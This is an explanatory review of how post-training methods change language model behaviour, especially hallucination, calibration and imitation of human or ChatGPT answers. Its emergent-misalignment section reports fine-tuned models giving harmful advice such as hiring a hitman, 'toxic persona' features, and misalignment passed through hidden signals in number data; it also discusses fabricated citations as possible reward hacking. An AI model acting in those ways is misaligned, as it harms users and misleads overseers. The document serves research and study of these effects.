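# How Post-Training Changes Language Model Behaviour, Including Imitation and Hallucination

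## Base models, post-training methods and what counts as hallucination

Post-training turns a large language model from a predictor of text into a system that answers questions and follows instructions. It comes after the model has learned from a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training affects the tone and length of the model's answers, how sure they sound, and how often the answer is "I don't know". It can also make answers more or less accurate. In the simplest method, the model learns to copy answers that people wrote. Critics argue that this teaches it to make things up.

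### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Pre-training, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in real documents. A model with only this training is called a base model.

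A base model continues a text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, from Meta, produced George W. Bush and then went on to mention John McCain, the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on the same base, named Bush in a full sentence, added the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models named Bush, but post-training changed the text around his name. The contrast can be starker with a direct question. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with more questions about capitals.

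Lambert describes an elicitation view of post-training, in which most of the ability is already in the base model and post-training draws it out. Lambert says this view fits light post-training better than the compute-heavy recipes used for the newest models.

### The main methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the token-by-token training on a much smaller set of prompts with example answers. At first, people wrote most of the examples, but other models now write many of them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that SFT is closely related to behaviour cloning, in which a machine learns to act by copying a demonstrator's recorded actions.

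A reward model is a separate model that scores answers. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give that answer the higher score.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in the early systems) updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what people want, so developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

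Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but skips the reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without sampling new ones.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's output using a program or an answer key instead of human preferences. The check might be whether a sum is correct or whether a piece of code passes its tests.

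A common order of stages, which the Tülu 3 models follow, is:

1. Pre-training on text, which yields the base model
2. SFT on example answers
3. Preference training, by RLHF or DPO
4. RLVR on tasks with checkable answers

Many recent systems repeat or rearrange these steps.

Jiang and colleagues reduce the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning to two objectives. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over answers from a fixed dataset, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward r(x, y) over answers the model has just produced, which is called on-policy training. SFT therefore pushes a model towards an answer whether or not the model had any basis for it, while reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of answers the model already gives.

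### Three kinds of error under one name

Broadly, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported, but research papers use the term inconsistently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A published "hallucination rate" can therefore refer to different kinds of failure, at least three of which need to be separated.

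One kind of hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer earlier in its training or under another wording. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) reports 14,987 correct answers, 842 errors despite knowledge and 7,356 cases of missing knowledge. Errors despite knowledge were about a tenth of the failures there, but harder questions can produce more of them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that fit only one of them because of a single decisive fact. In the hardest setting, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37%, and many errors persisted even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) isolates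 cases in which a model demonstrably can answer a question but answers it wrongly and assigns the wrong answer high certainty.

A different failure occurs when the model never knew a fact and makes up an answer. A fact counts as unknown here if the base model cannot produce it even when asked repeatedly in different wordings. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model answering that the construction of the Eiffel Tower caused the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

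Kim and colleagues propose a test for whether a model's error reflects ignorance or a lapse. They reword the question and vary the instructions to see whether any version produces the right answer. If one does, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. The test can only overcount ignorance, since an untried rewording might have worked, but the labels become fairly stable at about ten rewordings. The distinction matters in practice because the mitigation methods they tested worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

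The remaining failure is a statement that a supplied document does not support. For example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountains. The model's prior knowledge is irrelevant here, and even a true statement can fail if the document does not support it. *HalluLens* (2025) calls a conflict with the input intrinsic hallucination and a conflict with the training data extrinsic hallucination. It separates both from factuality, so an answer that is merely out of date does not count as a hallucination.

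Models can have high hallucination rates when answering questions about supplied documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models with trap questions about things absent from their documents. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, 17 of the models made up answers to more than a quarter of the trap questions. Model size was a poor predictor of the rate, which was 49.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and 40% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. According to the paper, this suggests that resistance to fabrication comes largely from training, though comparing finished models cannot show which stage of training is responsible.

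### Abstention and calibration

When a model abstains, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know", its error rate depends on whether the unanswered questions are counted. A model that attempts 40 questions out of 100 and gets 10 wrong has an error rate of 10% over all questions and 25% over the ones it attempted. A training stage that makes the model abstain more often can lower the first rate while raising the second.

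Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The confidence may be a figure that the model states, or one that researchers compute from its token probabilities. Suppose two models each answer the same ten questions:

| | Confidence in each answer | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 70% | 7 of 10 | 0 points |
| Overconfident model | 95% | 7 of 10 | 25 points |

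The two models are equally accurate, but a user who double-checks every answer below 80% confidence will catch all three of the first model's errors and none of the second's. The user will also check seven correct answers, because calibration alone does not identify which answers are wrong.

Real models give different confidences to different answers, so researchers group the answers into bands by confidence. Expected calibration error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, averaged across bands and weighted by the number of answers in each. It is 0 for the first model in the table and 0.25 for the second.

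### Tracing a change to one training stage

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. To measure a training stage's effect, researchers give the same prompts to the checkpoints from just before and just after it and score the answers in the same way. This requires published intermediate checkpoints, so this research often uses the Tülu 3 and OLMo families, which have public checkpoints after each stage.

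Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, applied the method to invented references. Twelve checkpoints from three model families answered 900 questions under four prompts. Compared with the base models, the odds that an answer contained a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high after SFT and 17 times as high after DPO. The final stage did not raise them further.

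That shows at which stage the change occurs, but not why. An SFT stage introduces new examples, a new format, a new typical length and new factual content all at once. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similarly abrupt improvement in OLMo 2 7B, whose failures to recall information from the prompt fell from 194 in 400 to 58 at SFT and then barely changed. The paper warns that such comparisons do not isolate the effect of any one training objective. To attribute a change to imitation itself, researchers need to train the same base model twice and vary only one part of the training.

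### What can mislead the comparison

The first problem in comparing a base model with its post-trained successor is prompt format, since the two do not naturally take the same input. Post-trained models take prompts in a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's words from the model's. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the small base model produced only gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. Researchers therefore usually give base models a few-shot prompt, which puts several sample questions and answers before the real question, but this means the two models receive different text.

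The effect can be large. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to matched pairs of models and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%:

| Model | Base, few-shot prompt | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, base model's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |
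| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |

Removing the chat template eliminates about 85% of the extra confident errors in Llama, two thirds in Qwen and half in Mistral. These counts do not really support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes in the model's weights account for most of the rise. Confident errors still increase four- to fourteenfold without the template, so training clearly contributed, but a study that used only the chat template would have badly overstated how much of the effect persists when the prompt changes.

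A base model can also fabricate fewer citations because it ignores the instruction to cite. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, the original three base models fabricated in under 1% of answers, against 74% for the post-trained ones. But across all four prompts, the OLMo 2 base model gave a citation of any kind in only 5% of its answers, so it had few chances to fabricate one. The label "base" is also not fully reliable. Qwen2.5-72B, which its developer released as a base model, responded to the request much as post-trained models do, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72%. Naboulsi has no explanation for this.

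A longer answer has more room for error. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), wrong answers tend to be longer, and simple length statistics often detect hallucinations as well as purpose-built methods do. Naboulsi controlled for length with a prompt that required a long answer but did not mention sources. Post-trained models fabricated in 34% of answers to the plain question, 45% when they had to write at length and 74% when they had to cite sources. Length therefore explains some of the increase, but the request for citations explains more.

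Grading errors can favour one checkpoint over another. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, describes a question that a base model answered correctly with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and its RLVR-trained successor answered correctly with the letter B in a formatted answer box. A grading program that read only the box marked the base model wrong. On 500 such questions, that program reported a gain of 30.6 points from the training, while a program that read both formats reported 9.8. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the gain that box-only programs reported on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from the change of format. On a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain did, so the effect of format has to be measured each time.

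The scoring rule for refusals can distort a result just as much. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) had successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B write 500 short biographies and checked the claims in them. One common score, which treats a refusal as a fully supported answer, rose from 34.7 after SFT to 72.4 after RLVR, while refusals rose from 9 to 229. In the biographies that the model did write, the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8%, a real improvement but a little over half as large as the rise in the score.

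## What supervised fine-tuning changes: manner, persona and older skills

### The SFT loss

For a prompt x and an example answer y, the SFT loss −log π(y|x) is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer, and p is the probability the model gives it after the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, as *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes, so the model learns to produce answers rather than prompts.

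The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the words of an answer someone else wrote, not on whether those words are true. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the example answer is "Certainly! It's Canberra." If the model gives both "Certainly" and "Canberra" a probability of 10%, each adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss, even though opening with "Sure" would have been harmless and answering "Sydney" would have been false. If the example answer wrongly names Sydney, training raises the probability of "Sydney".

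During SFT, the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues note that SFT shares this weakness with behaviour cloning, where small errors lead to situations the demonstrations didn't cover, and the errors then compound.

### Why a few thousand examples are enough

A base model can already match answers to instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model gives the real answer to an instruction a higher probability than a good answer to a different instruction. The base version of Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the fine-tuned version 77.4%. However, the base model doesn't tend to write answers, because many other continuations are more probable.

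Hewitt and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about a thousand example answers with the instructions removed, so it could not learn which answer goes with which request. An automated judge preferred its answers to those of a normally fine-tuned model 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model's rate was 2.4%. A model trained only on poems still reached 22.9% and wrote recipes and biographies on request. Training on chess games gave 2.1%, no better than the base model.

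Even without training, adjusting the base model's output with three handwritten rules achieved 24.4%. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the text, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. The answers-only experiment gave almost the same result on an OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included instructions with answers in its pre-training data. This check was useful because Llama's pre-training data may have contained some.

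### Does SFT teach more than format?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, a strong form of the elicitation view in which post-training teaches a model little more than which format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, with 200 that they wrote themselves. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

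Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the chat version of Llama 2 write answers, and at every token they checked what the base version would have written next. The chat model's token was the base model's most likely one 77.7% of the time and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most were stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", and words used in refusals. They also found that a carefully written prompt with three examples could make strong base models match or beat some of their post-trained versions.

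Token counts understate the change, though, because a single token such as "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal. Lin and colleagues also gave the base model the chat model's preceding text at each token, so an early change could redirect the whole answer and still count only once.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured correct answers instead. As they trained Llama 3 8B on more worked maths problems, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling. They also compared training on 1,000 maths examples with training on the 1,000 LIMA examples. The maths-trained model solved 46.5% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, and the LIMA-trained model solved 14.7%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the maths-trained model's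 in 0.24%. Preference votes are therefore weak evidence that 1,000 examples are enough, although the judge did favour the more accurate model on questions that need several facts.

Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the word with a measurable quantity:

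C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The true minimum length can't be computed, so every measured length is an upper bound. For Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K, where none of the unadapted base models tested passed 30%. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%. But the smaller SmolLM3 3B reached its best score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes.

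A little information raises a base model's score surprisingly far, but the last few points can take much more. This fits the results of both LIMA and Raghavendra and colleagues. After full post-training, SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Its post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of that rise. Even so, SFT on maths makes models better at maths, so the claim that post-training changes only format is too strong.

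### Copying ChatGPT's style

If SFT mainly draws out what a model already has, copying a stronger model's answers should pass on its manner more easily than its knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, after Alpaca and similar models had made such copying popular. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which.

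The workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone to be authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and in 98% of both the copy's and ChatGPT's. But when asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the copy gave a well-organised answer that was completely wrong.

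On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, more imitation did not help:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

After training on broad conversations, the model's score on Natural Questions fell from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training also failed to improve scores on coding and on a multi-subject exam, though using a larger base model did improve them. Some of the fall on Natural Questions may be due to format, because the test requires an exact match and a chatty answer can miss it. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training data and the tests, so the drop may not reflect seven points of lost knowledge. The lack of improvement across all the tests is stronger evidence than the size of that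 drop.

Their results showed that targeted imitation can help, as about 6,000 examples closed nearly two thirds of the gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT on factual questions. In later work, Jiang and colleagues describe how developers now routinely teach small models step-by-step reasoning with demonstrations from larger ones. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cite evidence that this kind of training creates new attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that help the model reason. The original finding still looks right for broad chat data and general knowledge, but "false promise" goes too far as a verdict on all imitation.

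### Emergent misalignment

SFT can change a model's behaviour with very little data. Only 13 of the LIMA training examples dealt with harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. SFT can also make a model less safe, even in situations very different from those in the training data.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment, an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained security flaws, with no comment warning the user. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as advice to hire a hitman to deal with an unwanted husband. Across eight selected questions, 20% of its answers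 were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Insecure code alone does not explain this. The same code did not produce a similar effect when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Neither did training on secure code or training a model to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the answers matters more than their content, since unrequested security holes suggest an assistant that means harm.

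A related explanation is that the model takes on a persona. Pre-training text contains many kinds of character, and a model that predicts this text well must be able to write like all of them. The easiest way for SFT to make malicious answers more probable may be to strengthen a malicious character in general, instead of teaching one narrow habit.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. One of the features that had become more active, which they named the "toxic persona", produced misaligned answers when they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o. Weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Fine-tuning on bad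 advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same broad effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. Further fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. When they strengthened a single feature, up to 62% of an aligned model's answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the idea that the persona comes from pre-training. Betley and colleagues found further support when they fine-tuned a base model on insecure code and it also gave misaligned answers, though they warn that insecure code and misaligned content were hard to separate in that test.

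Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe three competing accounts, based on personas, the intent implied by the data, and the training process itself. Studies supporting each account use different data and models, so the accounts are hard to test against one another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

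A misalignment rate of a few per cent is weak evidence of a malicious persona, although 20% or 50% is harder to dismiss. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a 2026 position paper, tested models fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences and on scatological answers. Using the usual eight questions and scoring thresholds, it counted 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned, compared with a rate of 4% it cites from another study for explicitly misaligned code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small details of the training data had a large influence. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, but differences in answer length explained most of that effect. This is a reason for caution about other quick cures, including the one with 200 examples.

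A single rate also does not show what kind of harm the model does. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviours had increased.

Inspecting training data may not reveal that it can make a model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which a misaligned GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. Researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned.

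### SFT and reinforcement learning compared

After training on a task, a model can also do worse at variants of that task or lose skills it had before. Several researchers have argued that SFT causes more of this damage than reinforcement learning.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) tested models on altered versions of their training tasks. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to reach a target number. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the altered test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule, while SFT made it worse.

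*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) found that models lost less of their earlier skills after reinforcement learning than after SFT, even when they had learned the new task equally well. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original model's. Many sets of probabilities can solve the same task, and on-policy training tends to settle on one close to the original model's.

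The formulas suggest why. In reinforcement learning, an answer's average influence on the update is proportional to its reward times the probability that the model produces it. An answer with a probability of 0.1% turns up about once in a thousand attempts, so it has little influence at first. SFT always trains on the example answer, however improbable it is. Jiang and colleagues show that the SFT update is the same as a reinforcement learning update in which the reward is 1/π(y|x), or one divided by the answer's probability, if the model produces the example answer exactly, and zero otherwise. The reward is 2 for an answer with a probability of 50% and 1,000 for one with a probability of 0.1%. SFT therefore pulls hardest towards the example answers the model was least likely to produce, even if the model already had a good answer.

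If this is the cause, weakening that pull should help, and there is some evidence that it does. Jiang and colleagues describe DFT, a method that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. This reduces the pull of improbable tokens, and it improved generalisation without reinforcement learning. A KL penalty may also limit changes in behaviour. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Soligo and colleagues used such a penalty to look for forms of fine-tuning that avoid broad misalignment.

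Still, the contrast is less clear-cut than the title of Chu and colleagues' paper suggests. Hu, Gu and colleagues review studies in which reinforcement learning after SFT recovered some, but not all, of the lost performance on unfamiliar tasks. It could not fully restore performance once SFT had badly overfitted the model to its examples. In controlled reasoning tasks, models generalised well if SFT had taught them the basic skills separately before reinforcement learning, but poorly if it had taught them complete solutions.

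Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse. Hu, Gu and colleagues also cite a study in which it narrowed the range of a model's reasoning so much that performance fell on questions unlike those in training. It can also cause broad misalignment, even though it stays close to the model's own outputs. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice or insecure code. The effect was stronger in a version of the model without safety training, but they did not see this difference with SFT. They suggest that the model's initial behaviour may matter more in on-policy training.

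## The argument that imitating people teaches a model to make things up

The example answers in SFT sometimes contain facts that their human writers knew but the model has not learned. Several researchers have argued that such examples teach a model to state things it hasn't learned.

The best-known version of this argument comes from a talk that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave at UC Berkeley in April 2023. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still cites it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman compared a base model to a knowledge graph, a network of facts absorbed from the training text. Fine-tuning teaches the model what to do with those facts. Suppose one training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the base model has that fact, it learns to answer from facts it has absorbed. Another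 example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the base model lacks that fact, the example trains it to make up a film title, even though the answer given is correct.

Annotators (the people who write the examples) can't prevent this by checking their answers, because they don't know which facts the model has. Goldberg (2023) expanded on the talk in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, writing that "supervised training teaches the model to lie". Goldberg applies this only to questions that a model answers from memory, not to summarising a supplied text or writing a story. When a training answer contains a fact the model lacks, the model may simply memorise that question and answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may learn a general habit of answering, and so invent answers to unfamiliar questions. Developers want SFT to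 generalise, so they can't count on the model only memorising.

The same problem arises when the example answers come from a stronger model. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, such as Alpaca, would hallucinate more because they have fewer facts to draw on. Goldberg adds that these models may copy ChatGPT's refusals on questions they could have answered.

### Why the best imitator guesses

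Leo Gao had already made a more general version of the argument in December 2021, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Let x be the prompt, a the demonstrator's answer, and z whatever the demonstrator knows and the model does not. The demonstrator uses both x and z, and gives answer a with probability p(a|x, z). The model has only x. Its average SFT loss is lowest when it gives each answer the same probability that the answer has among demonstrators responding to that prompt:

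p(a|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(a|x, z)

Sampling an answer from this sum is equivalent to drawing z from p(z|x) and then drawing an answer from p(a|x, z). So the best possible imitator acts as if it had guessed the missing knowledge and then answered like someone who had it.

Suppose someone asks a model where a little-known painter was born, and the model, based on its training, assigns a 60% chance to Lyon and 40% to Lille. The annotators it imitates look up such facts and state them without hedging. To imitate them as well as it can, the model writes "She was born in Lyon" 60% of the time and "She was born in Lille" 40% of the time. It never writes "probably Lyon", because no annotator did. More examples of the same kind won't change this unless they happen to teach the model where this painter was born.

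The problem can arise even when the model isn't missing any information. Gao describes an annotator who is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator. A model that is worse at arithmetic will learn to use the calculator just as rarely. It will also ask clarifying questions only as often as the annotator did, even if it needs to ask more. Developers could in theory fix this by putting everything the annotator knows into the prompt, but they will leave things out, and the model will fill the gaps with guesses without indicating that it has done so.

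### Counting the invented answers

Consider 100 questions, of which annotators answer some and decline the rest. A faithful imitator answers the same questions as the annotators, whatever it knows itself:

| | Annotators answer | Model knows | Imitator answers from knowledge | Imitator invents | Imitator withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators know more | 90 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Annotators know less | 30 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
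| Each knows things the other doesn't | 60 | 50 | 35 | 25 | 15 |

In the first case, the model answers 90 questions and makes up 40 of the answers, although a few of those may be right by luck. This assumes that it can tell which 10 questions the annotators would decline. If it can't and declines 10 at random, it will on average answer 45 from knowledge and make up the other 45 answers. A model that went by its own knowledge would decline the 50 questions it couldn't answer.

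In the second case, the model knows more than the annotators and learns to withhold what it knows. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it could lead developers to underestimate what a model can do. The third case combines both errors, which may happen when annotators are experts in some subjects but not others.

### When a guess becomes evidence

A model that has guessed must then continue from its own guess. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can make the problem worse. In its example, one box holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings of the expert's choices, but the recordings leave out what the expert knew. They show only that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

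When the model has to choose, it picks each box as often as the expert did, which amounts to picking at random. In the recordings, the chosen box always held the prize, so the model then predicts with certainty that its own box holds the prize, though the real chance is 50%. It has treated its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is, an error Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

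The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, written do(a), which carries no information about the hidden state:

- P(prize | a) = 1, if the expert chose the box
- P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2, if the model chose it without knowing where the prize was

A model that has just written "Lyon" may continue as if a well-informed author had written the word, adding details about the painter's childhood there. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and announces cheeseburgers again when the customer asks again.

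They also simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. When the model treated its own past choices as an expert's, it mostly stuck with a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it learned only from the payouts, it settled on the best machine in all three. These results match the theory, though three runs are only an illustration.

Self-delusion persists even if the model predicts the demonstrator perfectly, unlike the compounding errors of behaviour cloning, which matter less as prediction improves. Ortega and colleagues propose removing it by letting the model act and having the expert show what they would have done at each point. Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough in general, because they don't cover what would have followed from the model's own choices.

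The effect is small if the prompt reveals most of what the demonstrator knew, because the two calculations then give nearly the same result. They can differ greatly when the prompt reveals little, as with a question about an obscure person's birthday.

### Why base models also make errors

Gao's reasoning also applies to pre-training, because the people who wrote the web's text knew things that the model does not. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on the resulting errors. The proof concerns facts that follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from the others, and assumes error-free training data.

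Some of the facts in any new text will be ones that the training data never contained. A standard statistical estimate of their share, the Good-Turing estimate, is the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If many facts have turned up only once so far, many others have probably not turned up yet. A model that predicts text well must therefore leave about that much probability for facts it has never seen. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones are far more numerous. An unknown birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. In short:

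hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

The number of facts the model saw once only indicates how many facts it has not seen at all. The bound does not imply that the model gets the facts it saw once wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". For facts with no pattern, their bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

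error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that contain the only mention of a fact, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. Suppose that 20% of the examples about birthdays contain the only mention of that birthday, N is 100 million, and δ is zero. The two middle terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. The theorem also shows that this bound is close to the best possible, since a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%.

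This result follows from a more general one about a sorting task. The model sorts a set of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen falsehoods, by labelling as valid any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes text is at least about twice its error rate at this task, minus δ and a small term. Vempala (2025) explained in a talk on the paper that a model that can't distinguish valid statements from invalid ones will hallucinate. The general result also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

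The bound matters only if the miscalibration, δ, is small, and pre-training tends to make it small. Suppose the statements a model rates as highly probable receive 70% of its total probability but make up only 60% of real text. Scaling their probabilities down would lower the loss, so the model has not yet reached a minimum. The notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), from a lecture by Kalai at MIT, give a short proof that the slope of the loss under this rescaling equals δ. At a minimum the slope is zero, so δ is zero too.

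A model can avoid the bound by being miscalibrated. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, and neither does a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines all others, but both predict ordinary text very badly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and Vempala says that post-training could in principle reduce them to zero.

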